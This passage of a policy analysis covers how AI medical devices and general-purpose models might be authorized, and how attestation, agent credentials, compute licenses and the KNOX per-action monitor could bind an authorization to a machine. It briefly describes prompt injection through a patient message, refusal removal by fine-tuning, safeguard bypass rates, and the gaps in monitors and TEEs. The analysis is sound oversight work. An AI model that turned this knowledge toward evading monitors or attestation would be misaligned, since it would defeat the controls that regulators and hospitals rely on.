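Innolitics strongly supported trading premarket evidence for monitoring. It argued that a premarket study covers only one model version and one group of patients, while monitoring finds failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells this kind of testing and regulatory work, so it would benefit if the FDA adopted the idea.

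The exchange also depends on makers accepting a duty to monitor. MedTech Dive reported that when FDA asked earlier how to track the performance of AI devices in use, patients wanted stronger reporting, while device companies wanted FDA to rely on its existing rules. If FDA relaxed its premarket evidence requirements but left monitoring largely voluntary, patients would face more uncertainty without the promised protection.

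Industry and medical groups already disagreed about whether new rules were necessary. After an FDA meeting in November 2024, the device makers' association AdvaMed argued that FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology argued that the agency's pathways needed updating (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). UpDoc's clearance somewhat supports AdvaMed's position, but only for products in which the conversation feeds into fixed rules.

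### Fixing the context or giving the model less to decide

Both approaches make a product predictable. Fixing the configuration makes it more likely that an error rate measured in testing will still apply in use, while giving the model less to decide limits what each error can do.

For UpDoc, limiting the model's role probably contributes more to safety than fixing the model version and chips. Suppose a change of host doubled the share of misheard readings from 0.5% to 1%. Under the clinician's rule and the default limit, most of the additional errors would not change the dose, and the others could change it by at most 20% at a time. If the model chose the dose itself, a single error could turn 12 units into 120. Fixing the model version and chips would not prevent such an error, because a system can make rare errors even in the configuration that passed its tests.

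This conclusion is based on UpDoc's design rather than measured results, since no clinical study is public, and it applies mainly to the dose. Recognizing symptoms still depends on the model, and a missed symptom can bypass the lock, so the model's weights and instructions need to stay fixed between tests. A form with a checkbox for each symptom would make this step more predictable but somewhat less convenient than talking to the app.

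Other products cannot separate the conversation from the decision as easily. *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (Giese, 2026) describes a therapy product from Limbic that FDA selected for the TEMPO pilot program. In therapy, the conversation is the treatment, so no later calculation can correct a harmful reply. The maker can add checks on the replies and refer patients in crisis to a person, but most of the predictability has to come from testing the full configuration and keeping it unchanged.

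A drafter should therefore begin with the last row of the table, the step at which output takes effect, and decide what the product may do without another check. That decision determines how tightly to fix everything else. If a clinician's rule limits the result, an acceptance test for each new host may be enough. If the model's output goes straight to a patient who may act on it, the authorization should specify the exact weights version and instructions, and require the maker to repeat the safety tests before changing either.

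## Whether a general-purpose model can be authorized by context

The maker of an insulin app can say where the app's output goes and who checks it, but the developer of the language model inside the app cannot, because thousands of other products may use the same model. Suppose a hospital uses one model to summarize patients' notes, a software company uses it to write code, and a city uses it to answer questions from the public. A regulator could authorize each use, assess the model itself, or do both.

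### The case for authorizing uses

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed extending the operational design domain from automated driving to all AI systems. Khlaaf's version has five categories: the application, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm can arise, the protected characteristics of those affected (such as age or disability), and the assets at stake. For the hospital, an assessor might record that the model summarizes discharge notes, that doctors read the summaries, that the notes come from the records system, that some patients speak little English, and that the records are confidential. The assessor then lists the hazards under those conditions and rates each by multiplying its probability by its severity.

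Each intended use of the model would need its own risk assessment, because the same fault can have different causes and consequences in each. If the model invents a fact, then depending on the use, a patient may get the wrong drug, a program may fail to run, or a resident may miss a deadline. Without a stated domain, an assessor would have to consider every possible application, which Khlaaf calls intractable.

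Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. But aviation authorities also certify engines separately, and a manufacturer that installs a certified engine still has to get the aircraft certified. The comparison therefore supports assessing a component on its own, provided someone also assesses the whole.

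Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, reached a similar conclusion by looking at misuse. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click a link. The text resembles ordinary office mail, and the harm comes from the page behind the link, which the model has no access to. To reliably refuse to write phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer defenses outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses.

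They accept a few exceptions. A model should refuse to produce sexual images of children in every setting, because such images are harmful however they are used. They also support red teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things, as an early warning of what attackers may soon be able to do. Red teaming is a form of model assessment, although they would use the results mainly to improve defenses elsewhere.

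Engineers who build general-purpose models into safety-critical products have found it hard to rely on context alone. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What's Your Context*, discuss clinical assistants and automated driving, and warn that these models can be too complex for established, context-specific methods. They consider both the model and its setting, so their work supports authorizing particular uses, provided the model itself is also examined. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), on language models in cars, gives one reason for the difficulty: the company deploying a model has little control over its architecture and none over its training.

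### Dangers that follow the model

The assessors of the hospital's summarizer and the city's help line have no reason to test whether the model can help someone attack a power grid, so every use could pass its assessment without anyone examining that danger. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a May 2024 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures belong at the model level and others at the level of the system or its setting. This seems right, because an ability that is dangerous in anyone's hands only needs to be found once, and the model's developer is best placed to look for it.

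Biological weapons are a harder case than phishing. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the relevant information was already online, and that the difficult steps were obtaining materials, growing cultures and spreading the result. A model would have to refuse all bioengineering to be sure of not helping with any of this. But according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), developers have since designated leading closed models as "High" risk for biological and cyber misuse and added safeguards. Such a designation doesn't prove that an attack would succeed, but it depends on tests of the model's abilities, which an authorization for summarizing notes would not require.

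*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls assessing a model's general abilities "upstream" safety and assessing a system in use "downstream" safety. Its example of downstream safety is a humanoid robot. In a care home, the robot might have to limit its force when touching frail people, while in a factory the most important control may be a way to switch it off before maintenance.

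Upstream work looks for abilities such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon or automating cyberattacks. McDermid and colleagues compare these with what safety engineers call "particular risks", failures whose effects spread far beyond the part that failed. In aviation, a burst engine can cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once. For AI, their suggested example is a failure that hits the booking systems for every form of transport at the same time. Assessing a single booking system would not show how serious that could be.

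An authorization for use also applies only when a company offers a product, so it does nothing about a model that thieves copy from its developer's servers before release. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, criticized many policy proposals for failing to confront the "technical and strategic realities of safely creating powerful AI."

But testing a model without a context also has limits. McDermid and colleagues describe analyzing an electric car motor before anyone knew whether the car would have one per wheel, one per axle, or some other arrangement. Covering every arrangement was harder than analyzing one actual design. They also note that attempts to get around a model's safeguards succeeded tens of percent of the time in published tests, while safety engineers may aim for one dangerous failure in a million operations or hours. Even so, they hold that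 whether a model is acceptable depends on its use. A successful attack on the hospital's summarizer might produce only a silly summary, but the same attack on a model that can send prescriptions could injure someone.

### How the two assessments fit together

Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, combine the two assessments in a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. It has four linked parts:

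- an ethical argument about who benefits and who bears the risk
- a system argument about hazards in the place of use, and what happens outside it
- an argument about any model trained or adapted for the specific purpose
- an argument about the general-purpose model's abilities and safeguards

For the hospital, the third part would include the records the model searches before it writes a summary. All three uses could share the fourth part, but the hospital, the software company and the city would each need their own system argument.

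Information also has to pass between the parts. McDermid and colleagues suggest that model tests could identify general ways a model departs from what its users intended. Engineers could then work out what each departure would mean in a particular use. They already do this for chemical plants with a list of prompts, such as "omission" and "commission". The table applies three of these prompts to the example.

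| Deviation | Hospital notes | Code | Public questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Leaves out a penicillin allergy | Leaves out a check on who may open a file | Leaves out an application deadline |
| Commission | Adds a diagnosis that nobody made | Adds a command that deletes data | Adds a condition that does not exist |
| Wrong content | Gives another patient's dose | Writes to the wrong database | Gives another city's rules |

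Testing a model might show how often it omits information in general, but only the hospital can decide that omitting an allergy is worse than omitting a visitor's name.

Sometimes a hazard found in a particular use has to be fixed in the model itself. Habli and colleagues describe a system that learned to recommend doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. The system recommended sudden large dose changes, which can cause serious harm, in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. After the researchers changed the training to penalize sudden changes, the figure fell to 8%. A hospital that rents a general-purpose model usually cannot retrain it, so it would have to add a control outside the model, as UpDoc does with its limit on dose changes.

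The evidence for safety cases is weaker than their long use suggests. Habli and colleagues acknowledge a lack of robust evidence that safety cases work as a regulatory tool. They also warn that safety cases can become a paper exercise, as a review found after the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in 2006. Habli also coauthored the papers by Feakins and McDermid, so the agreement among these papers is not independent confirmation.

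McDermid and colleagues would also divide the work between regulators. The UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency, for example, would assess AI that plans ships' voyages, but it has neither the legal power nor the staff to judge risks outside shipping. A national AI regulator would handle those wider risks and direct uses of general-purpose models, and would share what it learned with sector regulators.

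### How the EU AI Act combines them

The European Union's AI Act sets separate duties for models and for systems. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* notes that different companies may be responsible for each. With some exemptions for open-source models, the provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. These duties apply whatever customers do with the model, but they are not an authorization, because the provider does not need a regulator's permission before release.

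The duties for high-risk systems depend on the intended purpose. The Act lists some high-risk purposes, such as certain uses in employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. It also classifies some AI as high-risk because it is, or is part of, a regulated product such as a medical device. The hospital's summarizer would be high-risk if it counted as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. The software company's coding tool and the city's help line would normally not be high-risk, although the city would have to make clear to residents that they are talking to an AI.

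As in US device law, much depends on the purpose the provider declares. The 2026 amendments make this explicit for safety components, the parts of a product that protect people or property. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the provider determines whether a system has a safety function, and functions that only assist users or improve efficiency do not count. This keeps convenience features from being regulated like brakes, but it also gives providers a reason to describe their products as assistance.

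The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* covers customers who change a system's purpose. Suppose the hospital sets up a general chat service to rank patients in the emergency department, a purpose the Act lists as high-risk. The hospital then becomes the provider of a high-risk system in place of the original provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must still supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and ways the system fails, and give targeted access for testing.

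The original provider can avoid this duty to cooperate by clearly specifying that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of service might be enough. The hospital would then have all the duties of a provider but little of the information it needs to meet them. Article 25 separately requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model for it. This requirement may help the hospital if the supplier is willing to sign.

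*Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) describes the purpose of Article 25 as "ensuring accountability follows control." That is accurate for control over the purpose, but the supplier still controls the model and can replace it. The text also doesn't specify how regular a use must become before it counts as a new purpose. A doctor who asks a chatbot about one patient has presumably not reached that point, while a department that does so for every patient probably has. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, from the Brussels research center CERRE, reported in June 2026 that the EU's AI Office was preparing guidelines on high-risk classification, responsibilities along the supply chain, and substantial modifications.

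Under another rule, described in Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a company that modifies a general-purpose model may become the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold would be 10^25. This keeps ordinary customers from becoming model providers by accident. However, compute is a poor measure of danger, because a small amount of further training can remove a model's refusals.

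The amendments also ban systems intended to make sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban extends to any other system that can foreseeably and reproducibly make such images and lacks adequate safeguards. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, a model cannot determine from a request whether the person shown has consented. Under the recitals, products intended for intimate images are expected to include a way to collect and demonstrate consent, which supplies the missing context.

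The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* give the dates now in force.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The original bans |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Most other rules, and the start of enforcement |
| December 2, 2026 | The new bans on sexual images |
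| December 2, 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems with a listed purpose |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The EU postponed the last two dates, partly because the technical standards were not ready. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of them, on quality management. Article 25 is in the chapter whose main duties the EU postponed, so the hospital in the triage example would not have to meet a provider's duties until December 2027. Until then, the Act regulates general-purpose models more fully than most of their high-risk uses.

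### Licensing competence

A medical license covers a field of work rather than a single clinic. Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (2026) and Freyer and colleagues (2025) take up this idea for medical AI, and a similar idea influenced the FDA's 2026 discussion paper. A regulator might examine a general-purpose model once each in clinical documentation, programming and public information, then let any company use it in the fields where it passed.

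This would greatly reduce the number of authorizations, but it relies on assumptions that hold better for people than for models. An examiner tests a small part of what a doctor does and infers the rest. A doctor who can explain a rare drug interaction can almost certainly copy a dose from one page to another, while a model that can explain the interaction might occasionally miscopy the dose. Open-ended answers are also harder to mark. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper about policing, argues that such answers have no settled standard of correctness.

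Errors are also distributed differently among copies of a model than among doctors. Suppose that each newly licensed doctor has a 1% chance of a particular blind spot, independently of the others. Among 1,000 doctors, about 10 will have it, and their colleagues may notice. If a model has a 1% chance of the same blind spot, there is a 99% chance that none of its 1,000 copies have it and a 1% chance that they all do. The average number is the same, but if the model has the blind spot, there is no unaffected copy to catch the mistake. A licensing exam for a model would therefore have to be much more thorough than one for a person.

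Medicine doesn't rely on the license alone, either. New doctors work under supervision, and a hospital decides which procedures each doctor may perform there. Each organization using a licensed model would likewise need to decide which records the model may see, who checks its work and what it may do unsupervised. The license could screen out models too weak to be worth testing locally, but it could not replace that decision.

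### Limiting access to named users

In 2026, some AI companies released models only to selected users. Under this approach, the developer or a regulator checks who the users are, and possibly what they intend to do, but may let them choose the task. For example, a security company could use a model to find weaknesses in its own software, while people without approval could not use it to attack others.

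Restricting access addresses misuse directly, without relying on the model to guess a user's intentions. It does little about errors, because an approved hospital can receive the same wrong summary as an unapproved one. It also fits some uses better than others. The hospital and the software company can give the developer a list of staff. The city can sign a contract, but nobody has checked the members of the public who type the questions. If a resident can get the help line to answer questions about malware, the city's approval has given that resident access to the restricted model.

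The city could reduce this risk by accepting only questions about its services and blocking other output. Safety would then depend on how the help line is designed, so somebody would have to assess that particular use. Naming users therefore works best for a dangerous model with a small group of expert users, and worst for a product open to everyone.

### Counting the authorizations

The table compares the approaches for one version of the model. The second column applies if there is one product for each of the three jobs. The third applies if there are 100 products from 100 companies: 20 for hospital notes, 50 for code and 30 for public questions.

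| What the regulator assesses | 3 products | 100 products | Dangers it covers | Dangers it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each product in its use | 3 | 100 | Errors in a known setting | Abilities that nobody in that setting has reason to test |
| The model alone | 1 | 1 | Abilities that are dangerous anywhere | Errors that depend on local records, staff or patients |
| The model and each product | 4 | 101 | Both of the above | Use by people who never apply |
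| Competence in each field | 3 | 3 | Poor general skill | Local errors and deliberate misuse |
| Named users | 3 | 100 | Misuse by strangers | Errors, and misuse through approved users |

Assessing the model adds one authorization to the 100 and covers dangers that none of the others would. The harder problem is the number of products. If the developer replaces the model twice a year and every product needs a new review each time, the regulator would have to do 200 product reviews a year for this model alone. Within seven years, those reviews would outnumber all the AI devices in Lunde's count of FDA authorizations. Change plans like PathAI's could reduce this workload.

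A regulator can also skip assessing uses in which errors do little damage, as the EU does. In the three-product example, the AI Act would impose one set of duties on the model and require a high-risk assessment only if the summarizer is a medical device. This saves much work, but a product's purpose is an imperfect guide to its risk. A coding tool usually falls outside the high-risk category, yet the code it writes may be used in a hospital's records system. The company that runs the records system would then have to test the code in that system, no matter how well the coding tool performs in general.

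### When anyone can download the weights

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that anyone can run a copy. This is partly an advantage for a company seeking authorization for a product. The maker of the hospital's summarizer could keep running the exact version it tested, on servers it controls, and no supplier could replace the model without notice. Authorizing that use would work much as before, because the hospital and the maker are both easy to identify and have a reason to comply.

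Article 25 of the EU's AI Act exempts open-source suppliers from the written agreement with the provider of a high-risk system, unless they supply general-purpose models. It is hard to see how the maker of the summarizer would get such an agreement from a developer that simply posted a file online.

Limits on use do not constrain a person who downloads the model to plan an attack, since that person will not apply for authorization. Limiting access to named users also fails once a single copy is published or stolen, because everyone else can then get the model from that copy. A competence license would still describe the original weights, but users could alter their copies and keep the model's name. The developer can monitor accounts on its own service, an advantage of closed models that Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, but it cannot monitor what happens on someone else's computer.

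*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that downloadable models are now close behind the leading closed ones and lack effective safeguards against misuse. A dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model may therefore be downloadable fairly soon afterward. Safeguards on closed models also fail under persistent attack, so keeping the weights private only reduces the danger.

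Testers have to assess a downloadable model for dangerous abilities before it is published, because the developer cannot recall the copies. They should also test versions they have modified to stop refusing requests, since users can make the same change. If the model passes, regulators can manage most of the remaining risk through the authorizations for individual products, but no wording in those authorizations can make it safe to publish a model that fails.

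## Tying the authorization to the machine by technical means

IDx-DR appears to have no technical control that enforces its camera limit. Such a control can be as simple as a few lines of code that check the camera's name in the image file, or as elaborate as a chip that stops working when its license expires. The table lists the main methods, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Method | What it can restrict | Stage in late 2026 |
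|---|---|---|
| Check of the image file | Sensor, image type, image quality, software version | Hospitals use it routinely |
| Attestation with key release | Software and weights on a server | Hardware is on sale, but published tests with model versions are small |
| Hardware-held agent credentials | One agent's actions on one outside service | Design |
| Signed compute license | Model, amount of computing, dates | Formal model and chip proposals |
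| Attested monitor | Each action an agent takes | Research prototype |

### Checks on the image file

Radiology equipment saves images in DICOM, a standard format whose header describes the patient, the examination and the equipment. A gate is a rule that the software applies before it runs the model. For a detector authorized with one camera, the gate could require the authorized camera's name in the header, an acceptable image-quality score and an approved software version. If any of these checks failed, the software would show an error instead of a result.

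*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 algorithms that Mayo Clinic developed and now runs more than 10,000 times a week. A program reads the header of each new study and starts an algorithm only if the entries match its rules. The clinic wrote these rules to send images to the right algorithm, but the same mechanism would also enforce an authorization.

A gate can also block images it should accept. The weekly count for an algorithm that maps nerve pathways in the brain fell to zero after the description attached to the relevant MRI images changed. The images were still suitable, but their labels no longer matched the rule. IT staff ran the algorithm on request until the team updated the rules.

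Missing and false entries cause different errors. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) examined the header field that describes each series of images. Only 12,580 of 22,274 entries (56.5%) gave the direction of the X-ray. If a detector were authorized only for frontal X-rays, a gate that required the word "frontal" would reject the 9,694 images with no direction, including any that were frontal, while a gate that accepted entries with no direction would admit them all unchecked. Both gates would also admit 364 side views that the header would have labeled as frontal.

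A camera's model name is probably more reliable than the description, because the machine usually writes the name automatically, while staff often choose the description. *Large-Scale Integration of DICOM Metadata into HL7-FHIR for Medical Research* reports that staff sometimes select a preset protocol for a different part of the body, which can leave the wrong body part in the header. According to *Medical Image Data and Datasets in the Era of Machine Learning*, a white paper from a 2016 meeting, removing patients' identities from files can also remove metadata that later processing needs. A cloud product that received such files might reject images from the camera its authorization names. *Evaluation of standardized DICOM labels assigned by a hybrid AI tool*, from June 2026, still describes inconsistent metadata as a recurring issue.

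Someone can also falsify the header, because it is ordinary editable data. A clinic that wanted to use an unlisted camera could replace the camera's name with that of an authorized one. The US rule for software that helps pathologists read slides requires the maker's risk plan to address "altered metadata", according to the text that Innolitics reproduces, but it leaves the method to the maker. A camera that signed each image with a secret key would make such a change detectable.

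A drafter should specify what happens when an entry is missing. Sending the image to a person for review is safer than running the model unchecked, and the patient still gets a result. But review takes staff time, so it only works if missing entries are uncommon. Mayo uses a milder option for new equipment, where an unfamiliar scanner model triggers an alert.

The file format can also crudely restrict which scanners a system works with. ArteraAI Prostate estimates the 10-year risk that a patient's prostate cancer will spread or kill him. According to Innolitics' *ArteraAI Prostate*, the software takes images from one Philips scanner and converts them from Philips's proprietary format before analysis. A file from another company's scanner would probably fail at conversion. This protection will weaken if the maker adds scanners under its change plan, because the converter would have to accept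 more formats.

Quality checks can also miss faults. Selby and colleagues' automated score caught only 34.0% of poor-quality X-rays, although it passed 96.7% of the good ones. It failed to detect scratches and missing pixels. When the team excluded images with those faults, the score caught all the remaining poor images (95% confidence interval 97% to 100%). A maker therefore needs to test a quality gate on the faults that occur at the sites where it will run.

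The software-version check has a more basic weakness, because it is part of the software it checks. Anyone able to modify the program could also make the check report the approved version number.

### Attestation, step by step

Attestation solves this problem by having hardware sign a record of the software. It relies on a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash.

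Consider a hospital that summarizes patients' notes on its own server, under an authorization for version 4.2 of a model. The maker supplies the weights in encrypted form. It also publishes reference values, the results that the server should produce if it has the approved weights and software. The process then has six steps:

1. As the server starts, each piece of software computes the hash of the next one and sends it to a security chip. The last item is the encrypted weights file.
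2. The chip combines each hash with the value it already holds: new value = hash(old value, new hash). The final value therefore depends on every item and on their order.
3. A verifier, which is a service run by the maker or an independent body, sends the server a random number.
4. The chip signs the final value and the random number with a key that never leaves the chip.
5. The verifier checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip, that the random number is the one it just sent, and that the final value matches the reference value.
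6. If everything matches, a key server releases the decryption key or a license that lasts, say, 24 hours. The server can then load the model.

Now an administrator installs version 4.3, which nobody has authorized, and restarts the server. The new weights have a different hash, so the final value no longer matches, and the verifier does not approve releasing the key. Sending a signed message saved from the previous day doesn't help, because it contains the wrong random number.

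Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tested a changed model, which the verifier labeled "Contested", and an old message, which it labeled "Expired". The verifier also rejected a forged record of the system's output, because the chip had signed a hash of the original record. The experiment used a software imitation of a security chip and a placeholder for the model's hash, so it shows that the sequence of messages works, but not that real hardware would resist an attack.

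Withholding the key for version 4.2 may not stop version 4.3 from running, since the new weights may have arrived unencrypted. The hospital's records system must also send notes only to servers with a current attestation result. Otherwise, the new model would keep summarizing notes even though the hospital had evidence of the unauthorized update.

Once the key is released, an administrator might try to copy the decrypted weights from memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of the processor or AI chip, makes this harder because the rest of the machine cannot read its memory.

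The authorization has to specify what the hardware measures. Sokolov notes that not all deployments include the model in the measurement. If an authorization required only "attestation", a server could comply by proving that it had started the right operating system, whatever model it then ran. The measurement can also include the system instructions and the list of tools, but hashing a patient database would help little because its contents change constantly.

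A measurement at start-up also misses later changes. If the administrator replaces the weights while the server is running, the chip still holds the old value unless the serving software measures every file it loads. A time-limited license helps only if the server must measure itself again before each renewal.

A longer license lets the summarizer survive longer network failures, but it also delays the effect of a withdrawal. With a 24-hour license that the server renews every 12 hours, the hospital could lose contact with the verifier for 12 hours without losing the summarizer. But if the maker withdrew version 4.2 because of a dangerous fault, some servers could keep running it for almost 24 hours. A one-hour license would stop it much sooner, but even a short network failure would interrupt clinical work.

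A security patch changes the hash just as an unauthorized model does, so the maker has to test each patch and publish a new reference value before hospitals install it. A change plan like PathAI's could state who may add reference values and which tests must come first.

### Credentials for AI agents

An AI agent acts through other services, for example by booking appointments or sending messages, and each service must check that the agent has permission. Many agents use a fixed key or token, which works like a password for anyone who copies it. Restricting an agent to one server achieves little if its credentials work from any computer. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source programs that connect AI models to tools. Of these, 88% needed credentials, and 53% relied on fixed keys or tokens. In a 2025 attack, malicious software packages collected 2,349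 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines.

Ganesan's design adapts passkeys, which let people sign in with a key stored on their device. A separate program, the authenticator, holds a different key for each agent and service in secure hardware. The agent can send requests to the authenticator for signing but never has access to the key. A person first uses their passkey to sign a mandate, which lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date.

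For example, a hospital could let an agent read the appointment list and send reminders until the end of the month, but require a nurse's approval for each cancellation. If a patient's message contained hidden instructions to change a prescription in the pharmacy system, the agent would have no key for that system. The model also could not disguise the pharmacy system as the appointment system, because the software around the model reads the service's address from the live connection.

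The hidden instructions could still make the agent send misleading reminders, which the mandate allows. The design works by controlling logins, so it also would not by itself stop the agent from posting the appointment list to a website that accepts data from anyone. The hospital would have to block such connections separately.

The design has four assurance levels, so an authorization can require a level of protection without naming a chip:

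- **Level 0:** The keys are in ordinary software.
- **Level 1:** The operating system protects the keys, without separate hardware.
- **Level 2:** Secure hardware holds the keys, but the agent's software is not isolated.
- **Level 3:** A TEE protects the keys and isolates the agent's code, and the hardware measures the software that runs the agent.

In the cloud, the agent would receive its keys only after successful attestation, and they would last for one task. Each request carries a counter that must increase. If the counter does not increase, someone may have cloned the key, and the service revokes it.

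Ganesan has not yet built the full system and reports no measurements. The protection is weaker on an ordinary laptop, where hardware can keep a key from being copied but usually cannot prove which program asked for a signature. Software does that check instead, and an administrator could defeat it. People may also approve requests without reading them, especially if they receive many.

### Signed compute licenses

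A compute license limits both which version of a model can run and how much it can run. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) describes a license that contains the model's identity, a computing budget, start and end dates, and a policy. The chip checks the license's signature and counts usage itself, without contacting anyone for each request. It stops running the model when the budget or the time runs out.

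The budget has to be in units that hardware can count, such as operations, tokens, running time or tool calls. If a summary uses 3,000 tokens, a 30-day license for 300 million tokens covers 100,000 summaries. A hospital that doubled its usage by also having the model rank emergency patients would run out of tokens after 15 days and have to explain the increase to the license issuer. But because the budget limits only the amount of use, the license would not reveal the change if ranking patients replaced the summaries and used the same number of tokens.

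Whoever holds the key that signs the licenses controls the system. If the hospital held it, the license would add no outside control, and if the maker held it, a commercial dispute could shut down a clinical service. Chandra and colleagues suggest giving the key to a regulator, an escrow agent or a group of representatives who must act together. They present a formal model of how people affected by an agent could decide whether it may operate, but they did not build the hardware.

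Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose chips that could enforce such licenses. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can inspect all data entering and leaving the chip. The maker of a model could encrypt the weights so that only named devices could decrypt them. The second processor could also stop the chip if it was too far from trusted landmarks, or if its owner had not installed a required update within, for example, three months. Opening the enclosure would erase the secret keys.

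This would let an authorization specify a hospital's data center, at least approximately, as well as a model version. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some form of it is feasible, but they acknowledge unsolved technical problems and expect early forms may have to compromise on security.

### KNOX: checking each action

Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, built a prototype that ties an agent's individual actions to an attested model and a set of rules. They designed it for regulatory sandboxes, where regulators can observe an AI system in a controlled setting before it goes on sale. It runs on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 chip, both with TEEs, so regulators can check what a model did without receiving its weights.

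KNOX divides the work between two models. Before seeing any outside material, a planner reads the user's request and lists the tool calls the task should need. KNOX creates a manifest from this plan that also includes the permitted operating-system functions, the privacy laws that apply, and the conditions for stopping. An executor model then carries out the task, and only the executor reads websites, messages and other material that could contain hidden instructions.

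Before each tool call, a monitor compares it with the next call in the plan. If the tool, its parameters or its position differs, the monitor blocks the call. KNOX records every permitted and blocked action in a chain in which each entry's hash depends on the previous one. The hardware signs the end of the chain, so removing or reordering an entry would be detected. The record also includes the hashes of the models' weights.

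A separate language model judges whether each disclosure of data complies with privacy law, based on the sender, the recipient, the person concerned, the type of information and the purpose. In Duddu and colleagues' example, a hospital's scheduling agent sends a patient's lab results to an insurer for payment. If the recipient were a marketing company, a different legal provision would apply and the outcome would change, even with the same model, server and data. Of the methods described here, this comes closest to checking how someone uses a result.

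| Check | Violations blocked | Permitted actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls match the plan | 100% | 100% |
| Operating-system functions are permitted | 100% | 100% |
| Stopping conditions | 100% | 100% |
| Privacy law, executor Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 96% |
| Privacy law, executor Gemma-3-12B | 81.8% | 92.5% |
| Privacy law, executor Ministral-3-14B | 100% | 90% |

The first three checks compare an action with a fixed rule, which makes the perfect scores less impressive. For tool calls, anything outside the plan counts as a violation, so the monitor would also block a second search that a hospital agent needed because a patient had changed her name. The plan must include each call's parameters, which is difficult when one step depends on what an earlier step finds. If the planner makes a mistake, the monitor will enforce it.

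Duddu and colleagues accept that some work will be blocked in a sandbox, where a regulator could use the share of blocked actions to decide whether an agent is ready for release. The same strictness would cause more trouble in a working hospital. The tests also used simulated tools that returned placeholder replies, so they do not show how often real tasks would depart from the plan.

The privacy results are less certain. The test set had 75 compliant and 75 noncompliant disclosures, and the team scored only cases where the executor sent the protected data. With Gemma, nearly one in five of the scored violations got through. A hospital should not rely on such a judge alone to protect medical records.

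With all four checks active, the prototype added at most 0.083% to running time for a single agent and 0.419% for several agents working together. Each hardware signature took about 4 milliseconds. These figures exclude the judge model's own running time. Running a model inside a TEE adds separate overhead, which was below 7% in earlier benchmarks. Blocked work is therefore likely to be a bigger objection than computing time.

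The signed record shows which operating-system functions the manifest permitted, but the hardware does not directly measure whether the server installed the matching restrictions. In tests, the monitor alone stopped only 74% of attempts to use forbidden functions, and the restrictions stopped the rest. Duddu and colleagues propose adding the restrictions to the hardware measurement.

### What technical binding cannot do

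Chandra and colleagues write that attestation delivers "facts, not semantics." It can show that a particular model ran on a particular machine, but not that the patient was one the model is meant for. ArteraAI Prostate, for example, is for men aged 55 or older whose cancer has not spread. Its only input is the slide image, so if a laboratory uploaded a 50-year-old man's slide, a fully attested server could still return a risk estimate. A gate could check his age against the hospital's records, but deciding whether his cancer has spread takes medical judgment. The product's instructions also leave it to a pathologist to confirm that the slide contains cancer.

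The hardware cannot detect how the answer is used either. The server's signed record would be the same whether a doctor checks a summary against the original notes or copies it straight into a referral. Reviewing logs after use may reveal some of these problems, but attestation cannot prevent them.

Technical binding also requires trust in the companies that make the chips and run the verifiers. An attacker who stole a chip maker's signing key could make a false server appear genuine. Attackers have also extracted secrets from TEEs by placing equipment between the processor and its memory. KNOX's security claims exclude attacks that need physical access. This exclusion is reasonable when the threat is a malicious website, but it is a serious limitation when the authorization is meant to restrain the hospital or hosting company that owns the server, because the owner can open the machine.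 Petrie and colleagues' tamper-proof enclosures are meant to address this, but they remain a proposal.

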